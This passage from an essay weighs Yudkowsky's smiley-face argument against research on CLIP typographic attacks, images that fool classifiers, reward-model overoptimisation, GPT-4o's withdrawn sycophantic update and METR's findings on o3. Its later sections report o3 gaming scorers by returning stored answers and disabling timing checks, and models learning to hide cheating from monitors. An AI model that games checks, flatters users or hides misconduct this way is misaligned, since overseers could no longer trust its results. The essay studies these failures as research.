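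CLIP could still tell the two apart. Other neurons respond to a picture's medium, such as drawing or photography, so an engineer could combine them with the happiness neuron to pick out photographs of happy people. Users can also define a new category by describing it in words, without further training. Yudkowsky was therefore right that noticing a difference does not settle how to classify it, but his critics can reply that engineers now have an easy way to specify the classification they want.

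Goh and colleagues do not describe a test with a plain smiley, and one neuron's response is not the network's final output for a picture. They also warn that the emotion neurons respond to signs of an emotion, which the person in the picture may not feel. An AI rewarded for activating the happiness neuron would have the same fault as Yudkowsky's AI with the perfect concept of a smile, because it could get its reward without making anybody happy.

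When researchers printed the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 per cent and "chihuahua" 1.5 per cent. In a test on a thousand photographs, adding the word "trash" made CLIP classify about 95 per cent of them as waste containers, although the lettering changed less than 8 per cent of each image. A written word is a much cruder substitute for an object than a smiley is for a smile. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a learned category can include crude substitutes, though CLIP is an old network and a current model would probably identify the picture as a dog with writing on it.

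### Searching for the highest score

The AI in Yudkowsky's example searches for whatever its classifier scores highly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran such a search with images. They used one network trained to recognise handwritten digits and another trained on 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program generated images, altered them at random and kept the alterations that made the network more confident of a chosen category.

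Within fifty rounds, the program produced images that the first network classified as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, though no person would have seen a digit in them. The photograph network was harder to fool. When the program altered individual pixels, the median confidence was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 rounds. When the program built up regular patterns instead, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence about real photographs.

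The patterns shared features with the categories the network assigned them. An image labeled as a starfish contained the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and a "baseball" had red stitching on white. Repeating a pattern many times often raised the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier learns only what separates one category from the others, so the range of images it assigns to a category may be much larger than the range the real examples occupy. Yudkowsky had made the same point with his two classifications that fit the same training labels, but he had no working network to demonstrate it.

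The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail badly on images found by a search. It also suggests that Yudkowsky guessed the wrong objects, though this doesn't weaken his argument. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures and mostly didn't get them, so an AI that searched this way might fill the galaxy with patterns that nobody would recognise as faces.

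An obvious remedy is to label the bad images and retrain the network, just as engineers could add smileys to the training set. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by giving the networks an extra category for images that had fooled earlier versions. They retrained the digit network fifteen times, until such images made up a quarter of the training set, but the program still found new ones as easily as before. With the photograph network, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

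Yudkowsky had said that there were no "bandaids" for this problem. The digit network's results support him, while the photograph network's results show that a patch can sometimes help a great deal. However, the photograph network may have learned to recognise the generating program's style. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar program into the extra category, so its new resistance might not extend to images made in another way.

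These networks are far simpler than anything Hibbard imagined, and before the retraining they had no "none of these" option. The search program had no information about the world and could change only pixels. The experiment reproduces the step from a learned category to an absurd high-scoring object, but not an AI with the goal of making such objects.

### The curve for reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language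 model's answers against these smaller models, and scored the answers with the gold model.

In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones by

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the true score follows the formula

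true score = d(α − βd).

Here α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. With reinforcement learning instead of selection, the formula became d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1, β is 0.25, and the learned score equals d. A score of 0 is the average for answers before any selection.

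| Answers to choose from | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

When the small reward model chooses from a set of answers, larger sets lead to better choices up to 148 answers. Beyond that, it increasingly picks answers that it scores too highly. With 24 million answers to choose from, its pick is on average no better than a random one, although its score is twice as high as it was at 148, where the true quality peaked. Someone who saw only the reward model's scores would think the answers were still improving.

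Gao and colleagues worked out the selection formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it successfully to predict the results with up to 60,000. They think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

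The curve supports Yudkowsky's expectation that hard optimisation will find the places where a learned measure is wrong, even if the measure works well at first. Other results in the study are more reassuring. The decline is gradual, larger reward models suffer less from it, and engineers who check the true score can stop near the peak. A language model with five times as many adjustable numbers did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. But the study compared only two sizes, and it warns that a much more capable system might manipulate the reward model deliberately, which could make the study's formulas fail.

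Hibbard's 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning, gets some support from a calculation in the paper. Suppose that people retrain the reward model k times while reinforcement learning covers the same total distance d, and that α and β do not change. Each stage then covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the stages gives

true score = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of fresh feedback, which grows with k. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, and it holds only if people still give accurate feedback at each one. Yudkowsky doubted they could once the AI was powerful enough to manufacture their agreement.

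Because Gao and colleagues use the gold model in place of human raters, their curve does not measure a second problem. Even perfect predictions of people's ratings can lead a system astray if people rate the wrong things highly. The paper mentions a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. This is very close to Habryka's prediction that an AI would learn what looks happy to its human labellers.

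Later work suggests that reward models are not the only cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The tests used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

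*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent and notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Engineers therefore can't use their results to calculate how many labels would keep a much stronger optimiser on the rising part of the curve.

OpenAI had a similar accident with a product in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This case is closer to Hibbard's plan than the laboratory experiments are, because the added reward came from people's expressions of approval. It supports Yudkowsky's view that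 such expressions are a poor substitute for what people want. But people noticed the fault and OpenAI could reverse it, which would be impossible in his scenario.

### Acting against an intention the model can state

An over-agreeable model might have a poor idea of what is good for its users, whereas Bensinger's genie knows what people want and does something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behaviour that resembles the genie's on a small scale. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by cheating.

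In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that performed a calculation quickly. The scoring software had already worked out the right answer to check the result against. o3's program found that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the scoring software needed to time it correctly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and all ten answers were no.

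Instructions made little difference on another task. When METR asked o3 to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought o3 could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large collection of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where o3 could read the entire scoring program. On one task in the second collection, it eventually cheated in every run. Access to the scoring program may have led o3 to cheat more, but those tasks may also have been harder.

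The results support the point Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bensinger cared about most, that a machine can understand what people want and still not do it. The results also seriously challenge Pinker's expectation that a machine able to interpret intentions would act on them. METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of what its makers intended, so it could not have known it was cheating.

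It is uncertain how much o3 knew. On some tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. It may also have treated some tasks as puzzles in which any trick was allowed. METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan, so the answer shows that o3 could recognise the conflict with the user's wishes, but not that it had considered those wishes while planning.

The results also don't prove that o3 wanted a high score in the way Yudkowsky's AI wants smiles. METR notes that a model receives no reward during these tests, and attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded similar tricks. This fits Turner's argument that reward shapes what a network does without necessarily becoming its goal.

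*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compares five models in four scenarios adapted partly from METR's work, using another model to judge the results. In these tests o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between understanding and conduct therefore varies between systems, which is some support for Ernest Davis's view that engineers can give a machine the right aims once it understands them. The problem persisted in August 2026, when METR reported that AI agents had carried out an attack that seemed aimed mainly at understanding how a test's scorer worked.

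METR found that o3 cheated while people could still catch it, and usually described in plain words what it was doing, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example behaves well until nobody can stop it. This difference helps critics of the example such as Pinker, who expects faults in AI systems to appear while people can still catch them.

Cheating may be harder to correct than to detect, however. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. METR cites work by OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect. A developer who stopped seeing crude cheating would then have to find out whether the model had stopped cheating or was hiding it better.

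### Loosemore's prediction

Loosemore predicted that a badly designed superintelligence would rebuild itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, governed by many weak constraints. Current AI systems are neural networks, and they share some features of that design. Most of their units have no clear meaning by themselves, and nobody writes their aims as a list of goal statements. Loosemore said swarm systems had more in common with such networks than with logical AI. CLIP represents some feelings as combinations of neurons, which he might have liked. It represents boredom, for example, as a combination of its "relaxed" and "grumpy" neurons.

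But ordinary language models lack the relaxation in Loosemore's design, in which elements adjust until they settle. They send signals forward through a fixed series of layers each time they produce a piece of text. In his LessWrong version, Loosemore counted neural networks only as subsystems of such an AI. Today's models are better described as similar to his design than as examples of it.

Neural networks related to the weak-constraint systems Loosemore described do not have all the strengths he expected. He described such systems as flexible, insensitive to noise and free of the brittleness of logical AI. Yet one written word affected CLIP's classification of the picture of a dog more than everything else in the image. His argument also required the constraints to fail independently, and Nguyen and colleagues found evidence against this in neural networks. Even when they averaged the scores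 of three image networks, their program found images that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 of the thousand categories. Loosemore could fairly answer that an image classifier lacks the wider knowledge that would expose the error.

That answer does not work for o3, which had enough information to report that its plan went against the user's wishes. Its behavior comes close to Loosemore's five-part description of a machine that goes ahead with a plan despite strong evidence against it. o3 is not a superintelligence and could not redesign itself, so its behavior does not refute his prediction as he stated it. But it does count against his broader assumption that an AI with plenty of background knowledge about people will use that knowledge when judging its plans.

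Loosemore would have to admit that the design does not prevent this sort of misconduct if he accepted today's networks as swarm systems, and if he rejected them, his only examples would still be human beings. METR's results give those human examples some support. METR also gave its tasks to people, who could earn more money by scoring higher, and knew of only one case of a person cheating in the way the models did. But it adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few of them did.
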